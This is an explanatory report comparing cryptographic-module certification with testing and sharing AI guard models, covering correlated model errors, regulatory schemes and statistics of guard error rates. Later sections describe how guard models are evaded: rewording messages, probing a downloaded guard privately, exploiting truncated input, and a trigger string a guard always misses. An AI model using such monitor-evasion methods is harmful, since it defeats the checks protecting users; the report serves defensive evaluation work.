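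The critics' best evidence came from a NASA experiment. A team that included one of them, John Kelly, collected 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method similar to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. Those programs did not fail independently either, but voting among three of them still reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Other limits are harder to dismiss. The longest of the 27 programs had about 1,000 lines, far fewer than a TLS library, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. More experience might not have helped much, since the student with the most background in this type of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not show that N-version programming is useless.

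The experiments give a reason to expect some protection from diversity in a market with four cryptographic libraries, but they do not support the model's one-in-160,000 figure. They also do not show how large the shared part would be.

### Whether AI models make the same errors

Diverse versions of a program may soon be much cheaper to produce. Shape of Code notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. But the versions may have similar faults if similar AI models write them. The same concern applies when a company uses several AI models to check each other's work.

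Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often AI models give the same wrong answer. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
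| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect on agreement. On the Helm questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rose to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added two percentage points. A buyer who picks the best model from each of four companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

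Kim and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 with similar results. Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

Part of the similarity may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which is much like Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the effect, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The newest models the study names came out in late 2024, so the trend towards similar errors may have continued or stopped since.

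The researchers also had some models grade others, which is closer to what a guard model does. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, and they often overrated models from the same company even more. A guard model might overlook a bad answer for the same reason, particularly if the same company made both the guard and the model it screens. However, exam questions are a poor substitute for deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for inputs that make a guard model fail, and agreement on ordinary mistakes does not show how often one attack would get past several guard models.

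### When everyone ranks candidates the same way

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem in hiring, where many employers may use the same algorithm to rank candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse overall, even if nothing fails. In their model, firms take turns choosing from the same candidates, and each uses either a shared algorithm or its own human recruiter.

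Suppose the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. If two firms each hire one person from its list, one of them gets the best candidate 80% of the time. Two recruiters who judge independently may each rank the best candidate first only 60% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The two recruiters together do better than the algorithm, even though each is less accurate, because the second can notice someone the first missed. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, since it is more accurate than that firm's own recruiter.

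Kim and colleagues tested this idea with real CVs and job descriptions, in a simulated market where language models ranked the applicants. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used one of the latest models from different companies. A random selection of models would have been more diverse, but the latest models were accurate enough to make up for their similar errors. This matches the 1,000-operator model, in which four components can do more harm than one if they are lower quality.

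Every firm can also reject the same applicant. In one simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so these rejections may not all have been mistakes.

The damage from this kind of monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a similar hiring market could lose and concludes that there seems to be no grave risk to overall welfare. This result offers little reassurance about security flaws, because attackers look for those flaws, while no attacker is looking for the good candidates that employers overlook.

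### Machine-checked proofs for shared code

Operators could keep one shared component and make a flaw less likely, rather than use diversity to limit the damage. In the model, if better checking cut the single component's chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of victims would fall from 50 to 10. The chance that at least half the operators fail would be 1%, compared with 1.4% for four independent components that each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Sharing also makes expensive checking easier to justify, because the work is done once for all 1,000 operators.

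A machine-checked proof is the most thorough form of checking. People or AI systems write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A small, trusted checking program verifies every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input the specification allows.

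Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but reading it is unnecessary because the checker rejects any step that does not follow.

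The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally, without a crash or memory-safety error, on any input smaller than 64 MB.

Heartbleed was a memory-safety error. An attempt to prove OpenSSL 1.0.1 memory-safe, using a test program that sent it heartbeat messages, could not have succeeded until someone added the missing length check. A proof that a program never crashes would not have ruled out CVE-2026-42770, though, because that flaw was a mathematical mistake.

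A proof can also cover mathematical mistakes if the specification describes what the cryptography must achieve. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents did this for libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One property the agents proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and are the first to connect such guarantees to the code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

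The libsignal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. If those lines are wrong, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. Their employer sells verification services, but Keles also warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that software described this way can still have bugs.

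A proof, like a FIPS certificate, covers only a defined part of a system. Claude's proofs apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few web servers use, and only to the parts of each library that the test programs reach. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a similar limit in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The system had a bug even though engineers had verified parts of it.

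Proofs that take little work to produce could also make diversity more practical, because each of four libraries could have its own. If each library then had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all four had one would be one in 100 million. But the libraries would probably use the same specification, and a mistake in it would affect them all, as happened with Dual EC DRBG, whose weakness was in the specification. Having different AI models write separate specifications might help, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those models would sometimes make the same mistake.

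## Scheme documents: how AI safety components are tested and shared

A company that needs validated cryptography can look up a named version of a module on the CMVP's list and build it into a product. As of December 2026, none of the main AI schemes certifies a guard model, or any other AI safety component, in this way. The schemes examine whole AI systems, the organisations behind them, or the auditors who check them. Companies mostly share AI safety components by publishing them for anyone to use, without a certificate.

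### What each scheme examines

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. AILuminate is a set of safety tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. NIST also tests AI models, and a new California law, SB 813, will give official status to some AI auditors.

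| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the testing | How long the result lasts | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Usually the system's own provider | Up to four or five years for an outside certificate | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | An accredited certification body | Normally three years, with yearly checks | Covered by the next yearly check |
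| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company behind it | AIUC tests, and an outside firm audits | 12 months | Covered by the next regular test, within three months |
| AILuminate | A chat model or chat system | MLCommons | No fixed period | New version needs its own grade |
| NIST's evaluations | An AI model | NIST staff | No fixed period | New version needs its own test |
| SB 813 | An auditor | A California state agency | Not set | No rule |

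A company that adds a guard model to its chatbot may get a certificate or a grade for the two together, but the next company to use the same guard model has to go through the whole assessment again.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

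Most providers of the high-risk uses listed in the Act will assess their own systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, self-assessment is the only procedure for seven of the eight listed areas, including employment and education. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes identifying people by their faces, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for the Act. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do such assessments. If AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, the assessment follows that product's rules.

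The Act uses the term "safety component" in a different sense. Under a definition that lawmakers revised in July 2026, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Such a system is high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product that needs outside assessment. An AI system that shuts down a medical device when it detects a fault might qualify, but a filter on an ordinary chatbot would not.

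The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards were late.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, is about organisations. European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A provider could meet the standard and still have a filter that misses a lot of harmful content.

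Other standards are further behind. In May 2026 the drafts on cybersecurity and logging were still out for comment. iTeh Standards lists the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, for publication in January 2027 and the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, for May 2027. If these dates slip, more makers of biometric systems will have to pay a notified body for an assessment, because they can't assess themselves against a standard that hasn't been published.

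The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it by a set deadline, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

The provider pays for outside assessment. The 2026 amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of some of these assessments, mainly for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office delegates the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The regulation does not set a price.

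### An EU rule that mentions filters

One EU rule that deals directly with filters took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans companies from offering AI systems that are meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

The European Parliament and Council list prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering among the possible precautions. They consider precautions adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They do not specify a test, a maximum failure rate or an approved product.

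This rule gives companies a reason to obtain a guard model but, unlike FIPS 140, doesn't limit them to an official list. They may still all choose the same popular model, but not because of a certificate.

### When an update requires a new EU assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. FIPS 140 is less strict about new operating systems, at least for level 1 software.

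When a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in advance in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore reduce later work by planning for a broad range of changes at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls this a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess the system later.

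It is unclear whether a new guard model would count as a substantial modification. CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and new safety thresholds. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

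CERRE also describes how updating one AI system can make another, unchanged system work less well. In its example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients after surgery and sets its alarms according to that estimate, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first vendor then retrains its system on newer data, as its documented plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates and may now work less well. No single system has had a substantial modification, so no one has to reassess them.

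When a changed product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer can skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites.

The transition rules may discourage some updates, even ones that would make a system safer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements start to apply, its provider has to comply only after significantly changing its design, so the provider can avoid the requirements by delaying a redesign. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

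### Certificates for organisations and AI agents

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must show an auditor that it has policies for AI, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own work. The auditors come from certification bodies such as BSI, the British standards organisation, which three national accreditation bodies have approved for this standard. These certification bodies usually quote a price for each client. A certified organisation can change its models every week and keep the certificate, as long as it follows its own procedures.

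AIUC-1 comes closer to testing safety components because it includes attacks on the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 requirements on subjects that include security, reliability and privacy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, certification has several steps:

1. AIUC helps the applicant fix any gaps in its policies, practices and technology.
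2. AIUC tests the running product for problems such as leaked data, harmful outputs and unsafe use of other software.
3. An audit determines whether the evidence meets the standard.

The start-up therefore writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and runs the technical tests. An outside auditor gives some protection against this conflict of interest. BSI audits the applicant's policies and operational controls, and Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says the technical testing "validates product guardrails". But both firms earn money from the scheme. They also certify an agent with its guardrails in place, so a guardrail's maker gets nothing it can pass on to other customers.

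*AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells AI customer service agents, says certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months.

Testing on a fixed schedule avoids the main problem with FIPS certificates, because a company can release a fix without losing its certificate. But if a company updates its agent the day after a test, the certificate could cover an untested version for almost three months.

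A guard model's maker could also pay for a test outside any certification scheme. BSI offers to assess adapted language models for quality, safety and fitness for purpose, and lists this service as an assessment, not a certification. It might suit guard models, since many of them are adapted language models.

### Benchmarks and government tests

MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety test for chat systems, in December 2024. The test sends a system thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and several AI models judge whether the responses are acceptable. MLCommons keeps the official prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them.

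AILuminate has five grades and no pass mark. Most of the grades depend on how a system compares with a reference based on freely available models. A system is "good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as the reference, and "poor" if it gives more than three times as many. The top grade instead requires fewer than one unacceptable response in 1,000.

A guard model can improve a system's grade, but the grade may exaggerate the benefit if the guard and the judge make the same mistakes. This was a particular danger in the April 2024 trial version, when MLCommons used Llama Guard, an openly released guard model from Meta, as the judge. If a company had filtered its chatbot's answers with the same version of Llama Guard, the filter would have blocked the answers that the judge would have marked as unacceptable and missed the same harmful ones as the judge. The chatbot could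 have scored almost perfectly while still giving harmful answers. Version 1.0 reduced this risk by using several judges, but the earlier results on correlated errors suggest that some risk remained.

NIST tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and also tests publicly available models. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The center scored named versions of the models but did not pass or fail them. NIST has also drafted guidance on how to run such tests, but it has no programme like the CMVP for AI safety components.

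### California's designated auditors

An early version of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These bodies could also have withdrawn certification from a product that no longer met their requirements. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

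That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, much as federal purchasing rules give vendors a reason to validate their cryptography. Lawmakers removed the presumption and the certificates before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

The final law, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated auditors could test the same model differently.

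The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these auditors. A company may pay for its own audit at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company, a court may consider the audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion. The law sets no expiry date for an audit and no rule on what happens when the company changes its model.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported when Newsom signed both bills.

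### Openly shared guard models and tools

Most sharing of AI safety components happens outside these schemes. Companies publish guard models that anyone can download, and a non-profit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) maintains free software for safety teams.

ROOST started in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. It announced that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several foundations. Its projects include Osprey, a system that Discord built to detect and act on harmful activity, and Coop, a tool for people who review reported content. Its funding is far more secure than OpenSSL's was before Heartbleed, but the money covers only four years, and several backers are companies that could use the tools themselves.

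OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard and released it in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model but gives no warranty. OpenAI paid for its development.

The company using the model writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads that policy along with each message and decides whether the message breaks it, rather than relying on a fixed list of prohibited content. The policy for the homework helper from the first section might ban any mention of gambling, while the policy for a sports site using the same model might allow it. A test with one company's policy therefore shows little about how well the model would enforce another's. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that its model can be slow and expensive to run.

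Other guard models have different terms:

- Meta publishes Llama Guard under its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Recent versions sort content into categories based on a list from MLCommons. If that list omits a type of harm, both the guard model and the benchmark may miss it.
- Google's ShieldGemma came out in 2024 under terms that let Google restrict how people use it.
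- IBM's Granite Guardian has the same Apache 2.0 licence as OpenAI's model.

Download counts do not show how many products rely on any of these models.

People who find flaws in these components have no single place to report them. ROOST develops its software publicly on GitHub, where users can report problems. It also set up a community there for sharing experience with open safety models. Meta's documentation for its Llama models lists separate contacts for model faults, harmful outputs and security bugs.

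An ordinary programming error in any of this software can get a CVE number. But no numbering system as widely used as CVE covers flaws such as a guard model regularly failing to recognise one kind of threat, so a company using the model may never learn that another user has already found the problem.

A company that downloads a model also controls its updates. It can test a new version before switching, but it can also stay on an old version for years, and the maker cannot repair that copy. If the company instead uses a guard model over the internet, the maker can improve it for everyone at once, but each customer's product may then change without a new test.

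### Who pays to test again

Suppose 200 companies use the same guard model in products that an outside body has assessed. The model's maker releases a new version that catches more threats of violence but also blocks more harmless messages. Each company may now need to have its own product retested.

EU law partly settles who pays for the new assessment. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for it, and anyone else who substantially modifies the system takes on that responsibility as its new provider. The law is less clear about a supplier that updates a component inside 200 other companies' systems. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath a hiring tool, and finds that the answer depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment.

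The AI Act requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule does not cover paying for tests, and it exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. The maker of a small open guard model may therefore have no obligations to its users when it releases a new version.

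The other schemes leave the cost to whoever wants the result. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate must keep up the regular tests, whether or not its supplier has changed anything. SB 813 does not mention the cost of a second audit. Licences such as Apache 2.0 do not oblige a maker to test a new version.

It would be cheaper if the maker had each version tested once and all 200 companies relied on the result, but none of these schemes has a procedure for that. The closest provision is in SB 813, which directs the state agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. This would save one company from paying for two audits of the same system, but it would not help the other 199 companies.

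## How far the comparison with AI safety components holds

No scheme yet certifies guard models, so nobody can observe what such certificates would do. The last step of the popular account, from Heartbleed to AI, therefore relies on analogy. Cryptographic modules and guard models are alike in that the system around them can make them ineffective. They differ most in how much a laboratory test can establish.

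### Who has made the comparison

Most writers who draw lessons for AI from security certification discuss it in general terms, but *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) considers FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria as ways to decide whether a robot deserves trust. It says FIPS 140-3 provides a clear method for evaluating modules at different levels, but criticizes the criteria as static, "once assessed, always assessed". That overstates the problem, because FIPS certificates expire and the CMVP can revoke them.

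*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) called for Common Criteria to cover AI. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) explains why this is hard. Patel used to evaluate products at an accredited US laboratory, where much of the work was checking products against lists. If a vendor claims that its product supports 12 combinations of TLS algorithms, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. An AI classifier has no such list, because its makers train its behaviour instead of specifying it. Patel considers it an open problem to decide what a certificate for a classifier should claim.

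Microsoft asked experts in eight fields, including aviation, medicines and cybersecurity, what AI developers could learn from their experience of testing. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker, the cybersecurity expert, calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success" but still the closest thing anyone has to an answer. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* adds that early design choices are hard to undo. That fits FIPS 140, whose rules were made for validating a fixed version but still govern software that changes every few weeks. Microsoft sells AI systems that new rules would cover, so it has an interest in which lessons people draw.

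Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on a Microsoft podcast that standards and testing can take an organisation 80% or 90% of the way, after which it must use its own judgement. He also warned that very high requirements can crowd out new companies. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) are more favourable, arguing in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* that cybersecurity shows how rules can encourage innovation.

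*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses Heartbleed to argue that organisations with slow suppliers will be in more danger once attackers have AI. The fix was simple, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the maker to rebuild and test the product, and never received it if the maker had gone out of business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about heavy reliance on a small number of AI models. Both arguments are about dependence on other people's software, and they apply whether or not anyone has certified it.

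### Right answers and error rates

One failed known-answer test shows that an encryption algorithm is wrong, but a guard model makes mistakes even when it works as intended, so a tester has to measure how often. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test dataset for guard models, uses the two most important measures. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks.

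An operator can usually improve a guard's recall (the share of harmful messages it catches) or its false-alarm rate by making the other worse. Many guards score each message and block it if the score passes a threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that one guard, with its threshold set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary conversations, caught an average of 5% of the harmful messages in a collection of outside test sets. At 1% false alarms it caught 44%, and at 10% it caught 65%. A certificate that gave a recall figure without the threshold would mean very little. Some commercial services, including ones from Microsoft and Amazon, return a verdict but no score, so an outside tester cannot see what a different threshold would do.

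The result also depends on the test data. In *GuardNet* (2026), one detector got a perfect score on data that overlapped with public examples but caught none of the harmful requests in a set it had not seen. *GuardNet* presents a competing detector, but other researchers found the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), all the guard models did substantially worse on newly written prompts than on published ones.

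People sometimes disagree about how a guard model should label a message. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 apparent failures of guard models and concluded that many reflected such disagreements. The review was partly a self-assessment, but ambiguous messages certainly exist. *Exstill* (2026) compares several guards on the same messages, and some of them can answer "controversial". It calculates each score twice, counting that answer as unsafe and then as safe, and reports the better result. Tests of AES need no such rule because each key and input block has only one correct output.

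The closest thing in FIPS 140 is the statistical testing of entropy sources. But a noise source doesn't change in response to being tested, whereas people may change what they write to a chatbot once they learn what it blocks.

### Updates and repairs

According to Patel, Common Criteria has the same problem with patched products as FIPS 140. Guard models would run into it more often, because they need updates to handle new slang, scams and attacks as well as to fix mistakes. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, says that responsibility for the claims made about an AI system should continue throughout its life. A single test before release cannot meet that aim.

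Guards that read the customer's policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoid some of this retraining. OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing quickly. The customer can respond to a new scam by adding a sentence to the policy, without changing the model. ROOST reports that the vast majority of open safety models added to its collection or released to developers in 2026 work this way. A FIPS-style certificate would suit these models poorly, because the certified file could stay unchanged while the model's decisions changed completely.

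Repairs to a guard model are also harder to check than the fix for Heartbleed, which any programmer could read to see what it affected. The maker of a guard model usually repairs it by training it on more examples, which can change its answers to messages unrelated to the fault. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* gives an example. With the threshold set at 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, the original guard caught 24% of a set of 105 requests, and a retrained version caught 89%. But false alarms on XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Another retrained version did almost as well on the 105 requests and raised the XSTest figure to only 4.8%, so the side effect varies with the retraining method.

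Code patches can also cause new faults, but a laboratory reviewing a patched FIPS module can limit its work to the requirements that the patch affects. If a guard model were retrained, the laboratory would have to repeat every test. That may not be very burdensome, because a computer can run a guard model on thousands of messages in a few hours, and running tests took up less than half of the 13 months that OpenSSL's latest validation lasted.

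### Adaptive attackers

Attackers look for weaknesses in both cryptographic modules and AI safety components. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the training that makes AI models refuse harmful requests to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. But attackers can target a guard model just by rewording a message. Rewording does not make sound encryption fail, so they have to find a mistake in the code around it or in how someone uses it.

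Existing certificates offer only limited assurance against determined attackers. In the Common Criteria evaluations that Patel describes, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and then tries attacks that someone with limited time and standard equipment could carry out. Researchers defeated one certified payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

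Publishing the component also has different consequences. Outside researchers can study public cryptographic code and report its flaws, and the algorithm remains secure even if attackers know every detail. A public guard model also helps researchers, but an attacker can download it and test millions of messages against it in private. Fortune (2025) reported that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so a company that keeps its own guard secret may still be affected.

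### Boundaries and the systems around them

A guard model's boundary, like a cryptographic module's, is easy to draw but also easy to put in the wrong place. *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla's announcement of a tool for switching between guard models, explains that most of them have their own code for preparing the input and interpreting the output. A certificate that covered only the model would miss mistakes in that code, which could make a good model useless.

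Suppose the programmer of a homework helper saves money by sending only the first 2,000 characters of each answer to a certified guard. A child who asks for a long story could then receive prohibited content in the part the guard did not check. Something similar happened with Heartbleed, when the validated module worked correctly but libssl leaked the keys.

A guard's usefulness also depends on the model it protects. If a chatbot already refuses most of the requests its guard would catch, as the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* implies, the guard adds much less protection than its recall suggests. The same guard might be far more useful with a chatbot that refuses almost nothing.

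Faults in ordinary software can expose AI systems too. LiteLLM is a shared program that passes requests to many AI providers and holds the passwords for them. TechInformed reported that its maker advertised two security certifications. But attackers planted a back door in the program in March 2026, and other attackers later exploited a database flaw. An expert quoted by SC Media said that a component with so much authority should get the same scrutiny as a company that issues TLS certificates.

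### A draft certificate for a guard model

Drafting a certificate for an AI safety component makes the differences clearer. The documents for a FIPS module are very exact about what they cover. For example, SafeLogic's *CryptoComply Native Go Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes version 1.0.0 of one software module in 71 pages. The draft below uses the same form for an imaginary guard model, ExampleGuard. The figures are invented, and each range in brackets is a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of test messages.

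| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | ExampleGuard 2.1, identified by a fingerprint of the model file |
| Boundary | The model, the code that prepares its input and reads its output, and the blocking threshold |
| Policy | Version 3 of a published policy on threats of violence |
| Test set | 7,300 unpublished messages, collected in October 2026 |
| Missed harm, English | 40 of 1,000, or 4.0% (2.9% to 5.4%) |
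| Missed harm, Spanish | 24 of 300, or 8.0% (5.2% to 11.7%) |
| False alarms, English | 100 of 5,000, or 2.0% (1.6% to 2.4%) |
| False alarms, Spanish | 30 of 1,000, or 3.0% (2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Attack test | Nine ways past the guard, found by two testers in 80 hours |
| Host systems | Two named chatbots, with the guard checking their answers |
| Changes | New test after any change to the model, its code, the policy or the threshold |
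| Expiry | 31 May 2027 |
| Caveat | No assurance for other policies, languages or host systems |

The version, boundary, expiry and caveat carry over easily from FIPS 140. The host systems correspond roughly to operational environments, but the CMVP lets users move a level 1 module to a similar platform because the same code should give the same results there. Nobody could assume this about a guard moved to a new chatbot, because the new chatbot's answers may look quite different from the old one's.

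A FIPS certificate has no counterpart to the guard's policy. Test results under one policy don't carry over to a company with a different one, which greatly reduces the value of sharing. A laboratory could test the guard with several typical policies to show how well it follows instructions in general, but the certificate would then not describe what any particular customer runs.

Buyers would also have to judge whether the error rates are acceptable, whereas an agency buying cryptography can simply require a FIPS-validated module. A buyer of ExampleGuard has to decide whether it can accept missing 4% of threats and blocking 20,000 of every million harmless messages. A regulator could set maximum error rates, but a children's service and a crime-fiction website would need very different limits.

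Patel complains that Common Criteria reduces everything learned in an evaluation to a single word, "certified", and suggests that certificates could carry more detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses a similar problem in audits of whole AI companies by proposing "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. The four FIPS levels instead describe how strict the requirements on the module are.

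### How many test messages are enough

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a guard misses fewer than 1% of harmful messages. The laboratory draws n harmful messages at random, and the guard catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The laboratory therefore needs 299 messages with no misses. If it plans from the start to allow the guard one miss, it needs a total of 473 to reach the same conclusion.

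A test that allows no misses would also often fail good guards. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch all 299 messages only about 22% of the time. Current guards are not close to passing. The larger version of *HaloGuard 1.0* missed an average of 7.7% of harmful messages across its benchmarks, according to its developers.

The laboratory would need many more messages if the regulator wanted the same assurance for each type of harm in each language. With 12 categories and six languages, it would need 72 × 299, or 21,528, harmful messages, plus harmless ones to measure false alarms. The messages must also differ in more than wording. If testers write ten threats and reword each one 30 times, the resulting 300 messages provide little more information than the original ten.

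Even a perfect test result would offer little protection against an attacker. The calculation assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages, but an attacker chooses unusual ones. If a guard misses every harmful message that contains a certain string of symbols, and one harmful message in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 299 would not reveal this weakness 97% of the time. An attacker who discovered the string could put it in every message, and the guard would miss them all.

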